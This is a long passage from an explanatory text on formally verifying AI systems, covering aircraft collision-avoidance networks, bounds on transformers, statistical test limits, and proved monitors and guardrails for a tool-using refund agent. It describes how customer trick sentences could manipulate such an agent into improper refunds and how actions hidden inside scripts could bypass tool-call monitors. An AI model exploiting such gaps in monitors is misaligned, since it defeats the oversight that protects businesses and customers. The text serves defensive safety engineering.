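| Ownship's turns | Immediate, at a fixed rate for each advisory | Immediate, at a fixed rate for each advisory |
| Sensors | Perfect | Perfect |

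The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies examined different networks and speeds. Both assumed ideal pilots and sensors, so harsher assumptions about them cannot explain the collisions in the prototype. The difference in speeds probably matters a good deal. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when they restricted the ownship's speed, and the HorizontalCAS proof required an intruder slower than the ownship. But neither study tested the other's networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from training.

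The proof of safety at restricted speeds is a weaker result than the discovery of collisions. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft also rounds their inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between checks.

### The proved region as a specification

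The theorem that people proved in KeYmaera X holds for any system that keeps to the safe regions, whether it uses a table or a neural network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, therefore turned the safe regions into a specification for a network verifier. In simplified form, where x describes the encounter, p is the previous advisory and N(x, p) is the network's new one, it says:

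`∀ x. safe(x, p) ⇒ safe(x, N(x, p))`

If the intruder is in the safe region of the previous advisory, it must also be in the safe region of the new one. Like the ten earlier properties, this one concerns a single run of the network. But it is also the inductive step in the human proof, so a network that satisfies it avoids collisions for an unlimited time. The verifier shows in advance that the network's advisories never need blocking, unlike the refund gate, which has to check every payment as it happens.

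Standard network verifiers cannot handle this specification directly, because they accept only linear conditions and the boundaries of the safe regions include parabolas. The researchers' tool encloses each curve between straight lines and gives the resulting linear problems to a standard verifier. Some counterexamples the verifier returns may lie in the gap between the lines and the curve, so the tool checks them against the exact formula. This is feasible because the network is linear within each counterexample region. The tool also groups cases, which reduced the number of queries to about 19,000, compared with up to 39 trillion that a simple expansion of the formula could have produced.

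They applied the method to VerticalCAS-type networks with 270 ReLUs each, for intruders in level flight, on a laptop processor:

| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | First counterexample | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 min | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 min | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.5 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.2 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
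| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.1 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.9 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.7 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.5 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network then advises a descent at the same rate. The aircraft collide six seconds later, although another advisory would have prevented it. Running times are long for the unsafe networks because the verification finds every unsafe region. Developers can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a backup system should take over.

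The two "safe" results do not cover "clear of conflict", so they do not show that the networks warn the pilot whenever they should. A partial search found that these two networks, too, give unsafe advice for intruders that climb or descend. The specification also uses the first theorem, which assumes that the pilot reacts immediately and requires every advisory to be safe even if it never changes. A later advisory may therefore be able to correct the unsafe advice in some regions, as with many of the conflicts in the tables. Other unsafe regions may never arise in an encounter that starts with the aircraft far apart.

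Still, the result required both methods, because no person could have reasoned through 270 ReLUs and the network verifier could not analyze flight over unlimited time. The human proof treats speeds, accelerations and the size of the collision zone as variables, so researchers could reuse it years later on new networks.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* describes how four current tools performed on 12 problems with neural controllers, including cars, pendulums, a quadrotor and a version of VerticalCAS. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, so they were far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

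The VerticalCAS problem covers ten seconds of flight, an initial height difference of 129 to 133 feet and four initial rates of descent. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach each took less than half a second per case. They proved the slowest descent safe and found collisions for the two fastest. The remaining case was safe with an average pilot response but not with the worst one. The full problem requires checking every possible sequence of pilot responses, which the tools did not do.

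Closed loops are harder because the tools overestimate the possible states a little at each step, and these errors build up. Most tools failed on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller acts 50 times a second, and CORA succeeded only for a smaller range of starting positions. CORA solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach could not solve it. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

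Training can make a controller much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot navigation network trained in the usual way, but 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's position. The verification tools could solve essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster.

### What made the proofs possible

ACAS X has few inputs. Each VerticalCAS network has only three, so 653,600 cells were enough to cover its situations. A fourth input divided into 40 ranges would have multiplied that number by 40. There are also few possible actions, with nine advisories in VerticalCAS and five in HorizontalCAS.

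The physics is also well known. A few equations predict where an aircraft can be in the next second, and simple limits on acceleration cover the ways many different pilots might fly. No comparable equations predict what a customer will write to the refund agent next.

Finally, everyone involved agrees on a definition of a collision that needs only two distances, whereas no such formula defines fraud or a pedestrian.

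Even so, all the closed-loop safety proofs for ACAS X and its relatives assume that the pilot eventually follows the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

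## What can be proved about a language model

The collision avoidance networks have only a few numerical inputs, whereas the refund agent's language model takes whatever a customer types as input. Suppose the shop wants to prove that the model never makes an improper request, meaning a call to `issue_refund` that a sensible employee would not have made. The shop faces three obstacles: the number of possible prompts, the lack of a formal definition of "improper", and the randomness in the model's output.

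### Three obstacles

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try practically all of them, because the model could misbehave on any prompt left untested. The shop could reduce the number of prompts by replacing free text with a form. If customers choose one of 12 reasons, one of 4 product conditions and one of 30 possible days since delivery, there are only 1,440 prompts. The shop could test them all, but it would hardly need a language model to handle so few.

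Rules 1 and 2 have formulas, and the gate enforces them whatever the model does. But suppose a verified customer wears a pair of $80 shoes for a year and then claims that they arrived damaged. A refund would satisfy both formulas and still be improper. The shop has no formula for whether a claim is believable. It could use a second model to judge each refund, but a proof would then show only that the first model never issues a refund that the second one rejects.

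The last obstacle is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to these probabilities. The usual formula never gives a probability of exactly zero, so any sequence of tokens is possible, including an improper refund call. The claim that the model will never make such a call is therefore false if the software samples from the whole vocabulary. (In practice, rounding can turn an extremely small probability into zero.) If the software always takes the most likely token, the model becomes predictable, apart from rounding differences, and the claim can be true. Otherwise the shop can only make a claim about how likely an improper call is.

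### Why attention is hard to bound

The bound propagation that works for ReLU networks also works for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but the bounds are much looser. The main cause is attention, the step that lets each token use information from other tokens. For each token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The score s_j measures how well the current token's query matches the key of token j. A function called softmax turns the K scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

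`a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))`

The output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these numbers.

A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both change with the input. Softmax then makes every attention weight depend on every score. Suppose there are two tokens, both with the value 10, and each score can be anything from −1 to 1. The output is always 10, because it is a weighted average of 10 and 10. A verifier that bounds the attention weights separately finds that each is between 0.12 and 0.88. If it doesn't also require them to add up to 1, it can only bound the output between 2.4 and 17.6.

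*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the exact minimum when the verifier knows a range for each score and a fixed number for each token's value. Raising one score while the others stay fixed either always raises the average or always lowers it, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. The average is smallest when tokens with low values have high scores and the others have low ones. After sorting the tokens by value, the method only has to find where to switch from high scores to low. For 128 tokens, this leaves 129 candidates instead of 2^128. In the example above, the method gives exactly 10.

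They tested this on small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens:

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Certified with standard linear bounds | Certified with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Photos of clothing, with further layers after the attention step | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

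The digit results are shares of the images that the network classified correctly, and the clothing results are shares of all images.

The improvement is large, but these networks have only one attention layer. In a test on artificial data, the share of cases the new method certified also fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. A conversation with the refund agent could easily have 1,000 tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get tighter bounds from the score ranges alone. Tighter bounds require information that the ranges leave out, such as which scores rise and fall together.

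Agarwal and colleagues suggest replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a numerical weight on each step, because people already know how to analyse such machines. Their conversion covers one-layer transformers and fills in a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table would have about 10^20 entries.

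### Certificates for pretrained models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied language models that other people had trained. They checked whether a model's answer could change if every number representing the input text changed slightly. For BERT-tiny, a small model that classified sentences as positive or negative, they certified 95% of the answers against changes of up to 0.002, in less than a second each.

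However, such a change is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. A customer can't type a word that is 5% of the way from "refund" to "return", so the shop learns almost nothing from the result about what happens when customers phrase a request differently.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, was harder to verify. For 45 of 50 prompts, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most likely next token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. When they included the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify this for only 20 prompts. Each of these certificates covers one token, but a call to `issue_refund` takes many, and each depends on the ones before it. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified only a property of the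 second layer's attention. They succeeded in 41% of cases, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

The results beyond the first layer are also weaker than proofs. To skip over the earlier layers, the method treats them as a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues set this allowance by estimating the error at 30 sample points and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A determined search found no counterexample in 450 checks, but the true error could still exceed the allowance between the sample points. They also have a formula that gives a guaranteed limit, but in a test on a small transformer that limit was at least 75 times the estimate, too loose to be useful.

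*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers models with more than a billion parameters, but it uses "certified" in a different sense. The method copies each layer of a model into a simple, readable program and measures how closely the copy's output matches the original's. The main test on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, used ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. On these prompts, the copy predicted text as well as the original, apart from a tiny rounding difference.

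A theorem checked in Lean extends such measurements to the whole model. Suppose the copy of layer i is never off by more than εᵢ, and no layer i can magnify a difference in its input more than Lᵢ times. Then the final outputs of an n-layer model differ by at most:

`ε₁·L₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + ε₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + … + εₙ`

The theorem is correct, but nobody has proved its assumptions for TinyLlama. Andric measured the errors only on the test prompts, while the theorem requires a limit for every possible input. The magnification limits are also very large, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for five layers that Andric analysed. If every layer had a limit of 160,000, the theorem would allow an error in the first layer to grow by a factor of about 10^109 through the other 21 layers. The largest difference Andric measured anywhere in the model was about 2.

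One could train a model so that its layers magnify differences less. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this would make attention less selective, and a model needs to pick out a few relevant tokens from many. Even a perfect result from BlockCert would only show that the copy behaves like the original, so if TinyLlama made improper refund requests, the copy would make them too.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

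A verifier with no information about how a network works has to allow for everything the network's weights might do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, what procedure it follows. If this succeeds, people may be able to prove more about the network with less calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

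Each transformer read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

Examining the weights showed that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 41. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

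These proofs divide the work between people and computers. People write a program that calculates a score from a network's weights, and prove that the score never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then runs the program on a particular network, and the running time is used as the length of the proof.

The explanation reduces the number of cases to check. Attention computes an average, so in the input 12, 40, 7, 25, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. If the network gives the right answer for all the simpler inputs made from these numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, it must also give the right answer for the original. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst case for their order.

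| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the full explanation of how attention depends on size | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less calculation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proof loses far more because the explanation is only approximately true, and the program has to count everything the explanation leaves out as doing the most damage possible. In line with this, Gross and colleagues found that the guarantees were better for networks that followed the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to judge explanations, and looks for ones that give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

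These small unexplained parts are the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. A language model has many more layers in which these errors could build up.

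Even the 95.3% guarantee would be too weak for the refund agent. The network might still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify any specific errors. The guarantee is also an average that treats all inputs as equally likely, but a dishonest customer will look for inputs that fail.

Explanations can also be less general than they seem. Other researchers had identified two of GPT-2's attention heads as detectors of repeated names (a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs side by side). Zhang and colleagues examined both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name. They could certify that one head keeps its main focus when the input numbers change by up to 0.0005 for all 60 prompts, but could certify this of the other head for only one prompt.

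Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain the mechanisms in a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which used to focus mainly on fully understanding these mechanisms, now prioritises research that can help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

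Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, explanations could become much easier to find. A proof would still need a limit on the combined effect of everything the explanations leave out, and Gross and colleagues could not find a good one even for a one-layer network.

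### What clean test runs guarantee

The shop can also test the agent and calculate what the results say about its failure rate. Suppose employees judge 3,000 test conversations and find no improper request. Let p be the probability that a conversation contains one. If the conversations are independent and p is the same for all of them, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is:

`(1 − p)^n`

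The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

For 3,000 conversations, p is about 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 3,000 tests would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. That limit still allows 1,000 improper requests in a million conversations. To lower it to one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean tests, and someone would have to judge them all.

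The calculation has several advantages over the other methods. It works for a model of any size, needs no access to the weights, and covers the whole agent, including its harness. It also doesn't need a formula for "improper", as long as the employees can recognise an improper request. If they miss some kinds, the limit applies only to the kinds they notice.

The 95% confidence also depends on how the shop runs the tests. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and after every series with a failure, an engineer rewords the agent's instructions and tests again. If the new wording makes no difference, each series still has a 5% chance of having no failures. After 20 series, the chance that at least one had no failures is about 64%. If the shop reports only that series, it will claim a tighter limit on the failure rate than its tests support.

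### Lower bounds on harmful output

Ordinary testing may never find very rare failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that looks for them in the model's probabilities. For one fixed prompt, the method calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

The possible answers form a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the model gives the probability of each token. Suppose the refund agent has a 1% chance of starting its answer in an unusual way and, after that start, a 2% chance of requesting an improper refund. This path has a probability of 0.02%. If the search finds a separate path to an improper refund with a probability of 0.005%, the total risk for this prompt is at least 0.025%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

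Once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues, as with any violation of a safety property, so the search can stop there and count the whole branch as harmful. The method compares the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, then prioritizes branches where the activity resembles that of harmful answers. Choosing the wrong branch slows the search but can't invalidate the result.

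Nazeri and colleagues tested the method with requests for dangerous or illegal help. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Each calculation could generate 1,000 tokens. The following results are for two prompts at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature determines how often the software picks less likely tokens.

| Model | Harmful answers found by ordinary sampling | 95% confidence interval from sampling | Guaranteed lower bound |
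|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 26.4% | 1.4 × 10^−17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 to 4.9% | 6.0 × 10^−7 |

Both models could choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. The upper limits from sampling are high because 1,000 tokens make at most a few dozen answers. For Llama, the lower bound shows that at least one answer in about 1.7 million is harmful. In one experiment, the search also found an odd token that had a low probability but was always among the ten most likely. Whenever the model produced this token, a harmful answer followed. Developers can use such examples to retrain the model.

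A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because zero is a correct lower bound for every model, including one that always gives harmful answers. At a temperature of 0.2, the bound for Phi-4 was zero, which only means that the search found nothing within its 1,000 tokens. The figures for Llama are consistent with any rate from one harmful answer in 1.7 million to one in 20.

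To prove that the model is safe on a given prompt, one would have to show that the harmless branches account for nearly all of the probability. For answers of 128 tokens with ten options at each step, the tree can have 10^128 branches. Short answers are much easier to check. If the refund agent only had to answer "yes" or "no", the shop could read the exact probability of each from a single run. But those probabilities would apply only to that prompt, and other customers will write different ones.

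### When past tests stop applying

The limit of 0.1% applies to future conversations only if they resemble the tests, and even a careful series of tests may not resemble them. Suppose the shop writes 30 customer stories and runs each 100 times. That gives 3,000 conversations, but if the agent always handles a given story the same way, the shop has tested only 30 cases. With n = 30, the formula gives a limit of 9.5%.

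Dishonest customers break the assumption on purpose. A particular sentence might make the agent grant an improper refund half the time. If one customer in a million happens to write it, it adds only 0.00005% to the failure rate, and 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss it. If someone then posts the sentence on a forum and one customer in a hundred starts using it, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, five times the limit the shop calculated, although nobody has changed the agent. The failures are also no longer independent, because a customer who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others.

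Honest customers' requests also change. After Christmas, many people return presents somebody else bought, so their details don't match the order. A new product may bring complaints that didn't appear in the test conversations. If such cases were rare in the tests, the overall limit provides little information about how the agent handles them.

A change to the agent has the same effect. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the old tests were run on a different system. Changing even one setting can matter. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0.

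The shop can reduce these problems by keeping the model's version and settings fixed, repeating the tests after every change, and having employees check a random sample of real conversations each week. Employees will notice a new customer trick only once it is common enough to appear in the sample, and by then the shop will already have paid some refunds because of it.

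## Proving the software around the model

A new trick or a new model version can invalidate the shop's test results but not the proof about the refund gate, because that proof assumes only that the model acts through its tools. Engineers can treat much of an agent's software the same way, by assuming that the model may choose any available action and proving that the harness still enforces the rules.

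### Assuming the worst about the model

Let s stand for the harness's records and a for any call the model could make. Let next(s, a) be the records after the harness has dealt with the call, whether it carried the call out or refused it. An invariant Inv that holds at the start will always hold if:

`∀ s. ∀ a. Inv(s) ⇒ Inv(next(s, a))`

The handwritten proof about the refund gate established this for both rules, no matter how the model chooses its calls. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) defines a controller as any rule for choosing the next action. The rule may depend on the whole conversation, change over time and use randomness. A language model fits this definition, even if an attacker has taken it over.

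This removes two of the obstacles to proving things about the model itself. The number of possible prompts no longer matters because the gate ignores the prompt, nor does random sampling, because the proof allows for every outcome. But the proof can cover only rules that have a formula, and the shop still has no formula for an improper refund.

The remaining assumptions concern the harness and its surroundings. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) lets an adversary choose every action and proves by induction that the system never reaches an unauthorised state. The proof assumes that the model can't read or change the monitor, and that the system translates each proposed action correctly into formal terms. The controller-agnostic certificates also require the environment's response to depend only on the action and the recorded state. This requirement would fail if the payment service treated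 a third refund within an hour differently and the harness didn't record when refunds were made.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The gate would still approve a refund to a thief who passes the identity check with a customer's details. The shop could reduce this risk by adding a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. The gate can check this rule, and the thief could then only trigger a refund to the real customer. When a concern can't be written as a formula, the shop can sometimes find a stricter rule that can. The drawback here is that customers who have closed their card account would need help from an employee.

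New tools can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the shop lets the agent correct wrongly entered prices. The agent could then raise the price of an $80 order to $800 and refund $800. Rule 2 would still hold at every step, but the new tool would have broken the assumption that prices stay fixed. Neither rule would cover a tool for sending gift vouchers, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands might reach the payment service without passing through the gate.

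A monitor that intercepts tool calls detects only the actions the agent declares, so it could miss a payment made inside a script. *Kairos* (2026) therefore monitors the agent at the boundary of an isolated environment, where all data must enter or leave. A simpler remedy is to refuse every tool whose effects the gate's rules do not describe.

### Checking workflows before deployment

Many agents follow a workflow, a fixed plan of steps in which the model does the work of each step. Engineers can check such a plan before anyone runs it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, describe workflows in Lean and check them in three layers:

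1. The first layer checks the structure, for example that every step is reachable and reads only information that an earlier step has written.
2. The second gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that earlier steps establish whatever a later one needs.
3. The third examines an actual run to find the step that failed, using Lean, ordinary programs and a language model as judge.

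Suppose one step of a refund workflow summarises the customer's complaint and a later step decides whether it justifies a refund. If the later step has access to neither the earlier conversation nor the summary, the second layer reports the missing information. Wang and colleagues found a similar error in a programming workflow, where the step that verified a bug fix had no access to the evidence it was meant to use.

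The second layer assumes that whenever a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition, which is nearly the opposite of what the gate's proof assumes. The proof therefore shows that the plan could succeed if the model produces such results, but the model may still fail at any step.

To see whether the check is useful, Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the second layer with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks. On 50 hard programming tasks, five models solved an average of 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. The check seems to pick out better workflows, but with only three in each group, some of the difference may be due to the particular workflows chosen. A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions.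 People reviewed 1,460 of these conditions and found 36 wrong, but correcting them changed no verdicts.

AgentVerify, another system for checking agents in advance, is closer to the worst-case approach. As Dantas and colleagues describe it, AgentVerify treats the language model as a component that may take any available step in a finite-state machine, and checks temporal-logic formulas about memory, tools, skills and human approval. For the refund agent, one formula could require an identity check before every refund, and another could forbid saving card numbers to memory. A model checker would then search for a path that breaks either formula.

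The result depends on the state machine. If it records that the agent saved a note but not what the note contained, the checker can't determine whether the note included a card number. If engineers build the machine from one recorded run, the result covers only that run. The evidence for AgentVerify is weak. Dantas and colleagues place it among the studies with a high risk of bias, which are mostly preprints and early-stage papers with limited evaluations.

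AgentProof extracts the graph of steps from workflows written in four common frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 steps took less than a second. AgentProof cannot check plans that the model makes during a run, and most realistic agents work this way.

### Keeping a skill within its declared capabilities

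A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to prove that a skill never uses any others. The method treats the language model as an adversary and has three layers:

1. An abstract interpreter reads the scripts and computes every effect they could have. It rejects a script if any of these effects is missing from the manifest.
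2. The function that carries out tool calls has a type that accepts only declared capabilities, so no other call can get through.
3. A solver searches all sessions up to a certain length for a change in the outside world that has no matching approved call in the log.

Neither of the first two layers is sufficient alone. A permitted call might start a script that deletes files, and the second layer would not detect the deletion. Analysing the scripts, however, does not restrict the calls the model makes directly. In Metere's example, a skill for summarising web pages declared that it would fetch pages and read files. The analysis showed that its script also wrote to a cache, so the developer had to declare this or change the script.

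The theorem combining the layers is flawed because it concludes that no undeclared capability appears anywhere in a session. Metere's definition counts a capability as appearing even when the harness refuses the request for it, and no harness can stop an adversarial model from making such a request. The argument shows only that the harness never carries out an action that uses an undeclared capability, which is the guarantee that matters in practice.

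The published software is also weaker than the method. It searches scripts for text patterns, which can miss effects that a sound abstract interpreter would find, and it tries short sessions one by one without a solver. Metere, the only author, gives proof sketches and a single worked example. The design is sensible, but passing this software's checks is not yet enough to call a skill formally verified.

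Even a complete proof would leave some risks. The agent could reveal private information in an ordinary message, which uses no capability, or a person could approve a call they should have refused.

### Contracts on tool calls

The same ideas apply while the agent is running. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for the conditions that programs place on a language model:

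- A prompt-only condition is an instruction, such as "never refund more than the price". Nothing checks that the model follows it.
- A code-checked condition is one that the program tests, as the refund gate does.
- A capability-bound condition holds because the model has no means of breaking it. If the shop offers only full refunds, for example, it could replace `issue_refund(o, m)` with a tool that takes no amount.

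A contract states what must be true before a tool runs and what must be true afterwards. For the refund tool it could be:

```
before: verified(o) ∧ refunded(o) + m ≤ paid(o)
after:  the payment service confirms one payment of m on order o
```

In *ToolGate* (2026), each tool has a contract of this kind, and only a valid result can change the trusted record of the state. The first condition prevents harm, but the second can only detect it. If the service pays $800 instead of $80, the harness detects the error after the money has gone, but it can still stop the agent from continuing on a false assumption.

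Contracts can also span a whole conversation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates such a contract's assumptions about the environment from its requirements for the agent. When something goes wrong, the shop can see whether the agent broke a rule or the payment service broke an assumption.

### Temporal-logic monitors and shields

Temporal logic has operators for rules about the past, such as Rule 1. In the following version of that rule, "once" means at some earlier point in the conversation:

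`issue_refund(o) ⇒ once(verify_identity(o) = true)`

The harness already stores the answer in verified(o), so the monitor doesn't need to reread the conversation before each refund. The operator "since" handles permissions that can end. For example, it can require that the customer has not logged out since the identity check.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind built in Lean, with a proof that its decision procedure allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the policy as interpreted in temporal logic. Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so the monitor doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation. The guarantee assumes that every consequential call passes through the monitor and that the monitor's data about the environment are accurate.

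LeanGuard's design would help the refund agent in two ways. It refuses a call when it lacks the data for a relevant rule. If the shop forbids refunds on orders with a fraud flag, a careless program might treat a missing flag as "no fraud", but LeanGuard would refuse the refund. It also records a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action before the first attempt finishes. *Agenra* (2026), another system with a verified core in Lean, likewise deducts quotas before running a tool. If the shop deducts each refund from the available amount before paying, two simultaneous $60 requests can't both get through on a $100 order.

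Sankar and colleagues formalised parts of the written policies for the three domains of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. An automated procedure drafted the rules, and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a monitor of tool calls can enforce.

A shield is a gate over a learned controller, such as one that steers a vehicle. Refusing an action may not be enough here, because two aircraft on a collision course will collide if the system does nothing. A shield therefore has to look ahead and keep at least one safe action available. The proved safe regions for aircraft advisories serve this purpose. The refund gate is simpler because paying nothing never breaks Rule 1 or Rule 2.

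### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers gates that must stop every violation without interfering with an agent that follows the rules. Such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties for which it can determine, from the actions so far and the proposed one, whether a violation would occur. The result assumes that the gate has correct answers to any factual questions in the rule and that refusing an action is never itself a violation.

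Ray's counterexample is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate has to allow or refuse a payment before the agent sends the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the agent might never confirm it, and if it refuses, it might block a payment that the agent would have confirmed. No gate can rule out both mistakes, because its decision can't depend on what the agent does later.

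A more powerful monitor can hold the payment and release it only when the agent sends the confirmation. *Kairos* does this by keeping an action's effects in a staging area until the monitor accepts them. If the monitor later refuses a held action, it has to notify the agent, or the agent will carry on as if the action had succeeded. Holding actions also requires tools whose effects can be delayed.

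Blocking or holding calls cannot make the model request a justified refund, with or without a 14-day deadline. The harness would have to act by itself, for instance by passing every unresolved claim to an employee after ten days. The shop can then prove that no claim is forgotten, but whether it keeps its promise to pay depends on the employee.

### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

A proof about a physical system is useful only while the system behaves as the proof assumes. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for KeYmaera X, turns the proof's model into a monitor that checks during operation whether the system's behavior fits the model.

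ModelPlex starts from the question of whether the model allows the change that the sensors have just measured. Suppose a proof assumes that two aircraft approach each other at a constant speed c of at most 2,400 feet per second, and the monitor runs once a second. Let r be the old distance and r⁺ the new one. The model allows the change if:

`∃ c. 0 ≤ c ≤ 2400 ∧ r⁺ = r − c`

A computer in flight can't try every value of c. ModelPlex therefore uses the prover to turn the question into a condition on the measured values alone:

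`r − 2400 ≤ r⁺ ≤ r`

This condition is quick to check, and because each step of its derivation is part of a proof, nobody has to trust a programmer's translation of the model. ModelPlex can derive a similar condition for the controller's decisions, and the system checks each decision against it before acting. The controller can be a neural network, since the condition concerns only its output. If a check fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

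The monitor detects violations of physical assumptions only after they happen, so the fallback needs enough room to recover. The monitor also relies on the sensors.

The shop could use the same idea to check its environment model. The proof of Rule 2 assumes that nobody else refunds the same orders. If the harness has recorded $50 in refunds and the next lookup returns $80, either somebody else has refunded the other $30 or one of the records is wrong. The harness should then stop refunds on that order and alert an employee.

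### A monitor tested on recorded attacks

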